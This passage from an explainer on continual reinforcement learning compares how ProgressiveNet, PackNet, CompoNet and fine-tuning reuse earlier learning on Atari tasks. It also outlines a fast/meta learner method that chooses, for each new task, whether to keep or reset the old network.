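The other methods in the table reuse earlier learning in different ways. *ProgressiveNet* freezes the old networks and adds a new, randomly initialized network that can use the outputs of their hidden layers. *PackNet* stores all the tasks in one network and protects the weights used for earlier tasks. *CompoNet*, introduced by Malagón and colleagues, also freezes the old networks, but its new network takes their action probabilities as input. The new network mixes those probabilities according to the current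 screen and then adds its own correction.

On Space Invaders, forward transfer was 0.10 for ProgressiveNet, 0.73 for fine-tuning and 0.74 for CompoNet. Fine-tuning and CompoNet give the agent direct access to old behaviour, while ProgressiveNet gives it old features but requires it to learn a new policy. The gap suggests that much of the benefit came from already knowing how to play. But the methods differ in other ways, and the experiments with frozen Rainbow layers show that old features can be enough when the agent has more time to learn new behaviour.

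Malagón and colleagues also tested whether CompoNet could ignore useless old policies. They gave it five policies that produced random action probabilities and trained it on a mode of Space Invaders. It learned about as well as an agent trained from scratch, or slightly better. Random outputs are fairly easy to ignore, however, and an old policy that consistently chooses the wrong action, as in the corridor with the moved goal, would be a harder test.

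### Choosing whether to keep the old network

If some transitions help and others harm, an agent could check which kind it faces before deciding what to keep. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method around this idea in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. One version is for agents that learn Q-values and another is for agents that learn a policy directly. The method uses two networks, a *fast learner* that trains on the current task and a *meta learner* that combines what the agent learned on all earlier tasks.

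When a new task arrives, the Q-learning version works as follows:

1. It briefly tests three candidates on the task: the previous fast learner, the meta learner and a network with random weights.
2. It starts from whichever earns the most reward. If the random network wins, this amounts to a full reset.
3. If the meta learner wins, its weights can't simply be copied, because it stores a policy and the fast learner needs Q-values. The fast learner instead receives a penalty early in training for departing from the meta learner's policy.
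4. After training, the meta learner updates itself on a small sample of states and actions from every task so far, about 1% or 2% of the training data.

The reason for storing a policy is that Q-values depend on the scale of the rewards. Sun and colleagues define the distance between two tasks as the difference between either their best Q-values or their best policies. Two tasks that differ only in reward scale can have very different Q-values but the same best policy. They prefer to compare policies because Q-values from tasks with large rewards would otherwise count for more than those from tasks with small ones.

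The method outperformed the tested alternatives on image-based and robot-control benchmarks. Its first step is weak because an agent's score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of its score afterwards. In the Freeway experiments of Rusu and colleagues, the source agent could at first hardly ever cross the thicker traffic under either collision rule. Under the milder rule, fine-tuning raised its score well above that of an agent trained from scratch, but under the harsher rule its score stayed at zero. A short test could hardly be used to distinguish these cases, although keeping the old network was right only under the milder rule.
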